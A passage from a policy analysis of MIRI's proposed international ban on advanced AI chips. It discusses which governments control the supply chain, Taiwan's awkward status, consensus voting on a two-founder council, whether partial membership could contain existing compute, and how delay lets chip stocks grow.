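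A ban would need new laws in every country with an important part of the supply chain. The table shows what could go wrong if one of the main governments refused while the others complied.

| Government | What it controls | If it alone refused |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most chip designers, Micron, many toolmakers | Most of the world's AI chips would escape the ban |
| China | SMIC, CXMT, Huawei | A second supply chain would operate without inspectors |
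| Taiwan | TSMC | Nobody could count most new logic dies |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Nobody could count most new HBM |
| Netherlands | ASML | Countries outside the ban might buy EUV machines |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, key chipmaking chemicals | Outsiders could still equip and supply factories |

Germany belongs on a longer list, because its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and lasers for ASML's EUV machines.

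#### Taiwan

Copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, as MIRI suggests, would let inspectors in but would not give Taipei a vote or an obvious way to sign the agreement. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it might insist on declaring TSMC's factories in its own register or describe its inspectors' visits as a domestic matter. Taipei would reject both.

Taiwan's membership in the World Trade Organization is another precedent. Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", which let it belong alongside China without anyone agreeing that it was a state. A chip agreement could use similar wording. The September draft would make this easier, since the ISIA could send inspectors from neutral countries. Under the November draft, China would have a strong claim to send its own inspectors.

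American law might reach TSMC even without Taiwan's membership. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 after the United States extended its export rules to foreign factories that use American technology. The United States could similarly require TSMC to admit inspectors as a condition of access to American tools and software. TSMC would almost certainly comply, but Taiwan's government would have good reason to resent a system that China helped to run and Taiwan did not.

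No arrangement of this kind would survive a war over Taiwan. Fighting could destroy the factories or leave them under Chinese control, and either outcome would remove the best place to count new chips.

#### A council of two

MIRI has written that Taiwan and the Netherlands would be key players alongside the United States and China. But under the November draft, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would all start without a seat on the Executive Council.

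Adding members would be fairer but slower, because the Council acts by consensus. If each government independently blocked one proposal in ten, two governments would approve 81% of proposals and six would approve 53%. A better compromise might be to give supplier countries a vote only on matters that affect their own companies.

Consensus also provides no way to settle an accusation by one founder against the other. If American inspectors believed SMIC was hiding wafers, China could veto any finding against it. The November draft partly avoids this by letting each country verify compliance for itself and respond without waiting for the Council, but neither would have to accept the other's evidence. *AI 2040*, a critique of the rival Plan A, criticizes the plan for detailing how to make computing visible to governments without including a procedure for making decisions. MIRI's draft has a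 procedure, but it could fail in a dispute between the two founders, which is the dispute that matters most.

### Would partial membership be enough?

MIRI argues that a ban could work without every country taking part. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders could not buy new chips, and their old ones would wear out. Members would offer supervised computing and technical help to countries that joined, and would block imports of AI services from the rest. A country that tried to build a superintelligence anyway would face sanctions, then sabotage or the seizure of its hardware.

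This argument is convincing for new chips, because no country outside that group makes EUV machines or HBM, and none could start within a few years.

The argument that concentrated production makes the duties enforceable is less convincing for chips that outsiders already own. About 18% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. If the owners of a tenth of that capacity stayed outside the ban, they would have 720,000 H100-equivalents out of a world stock of 40 million, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 16 days. If a fifth of their chips wore out each year, they would still have 236,000 after five years and could do the same run in 50 days. MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips have to join.

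Better algorithms could cancel even that slow decline. A country that loses a fifth of its chips each year keeps the same effective capacity if its algorithms become 1.25 times as efficient each year. Worldwide, the historical rate is about threefold a year. Researchers in one isolated country would probably not match that pace, but they would not need to come close. MIRI thinks a rogue state with little computing power would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage. That may be right for a country that starts with a few hundred chips, but one that starts with hundreds of thousands would be a threat from the beginning.

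Members could then do no more through supply controls and would have to rely on pressure or force. That might work against a small state that depends on trade with them, but they could not safely bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. Partial membership would probably be enough only if the countries left out had few chips and little ability to resist.

### The cost of waiting

Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes AI hardware more likely to spread and supply-chain bottlenecks more likely to loosen. Events since they wrote in late 2025 strongly support the first part of this warning. The world's stock of AI chips has roughly doubled, from 20 million H100-equivalents to perhaps 40 million, and governments would have to find all of them.

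The bottlenecks have mostly held. ASML is still the only maker of EUV machines, TSMC's share of foundry revenue reached a record in 2026, and Huawei has fallen further behind Nvidia even while making more chips. The US House Select Committee on China also concludes in a report that America and its allies still control the key chokepoints. Two American start-ups hope to change this. xLight is developing a different source of EUV light for ASML's machines, and Substrate wants to replace those machines with X-ray lithography. Both are at an early stage, and a ban would probably restrict their research.

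Concentration is falling fastest in memory production. In 2026, Chinese high-bandwidth memory will go into Huawei chips with a total capacity of about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Under optimistic assumptions about China's factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If inspectors missed 1% of that output, the hidden chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two to three months.
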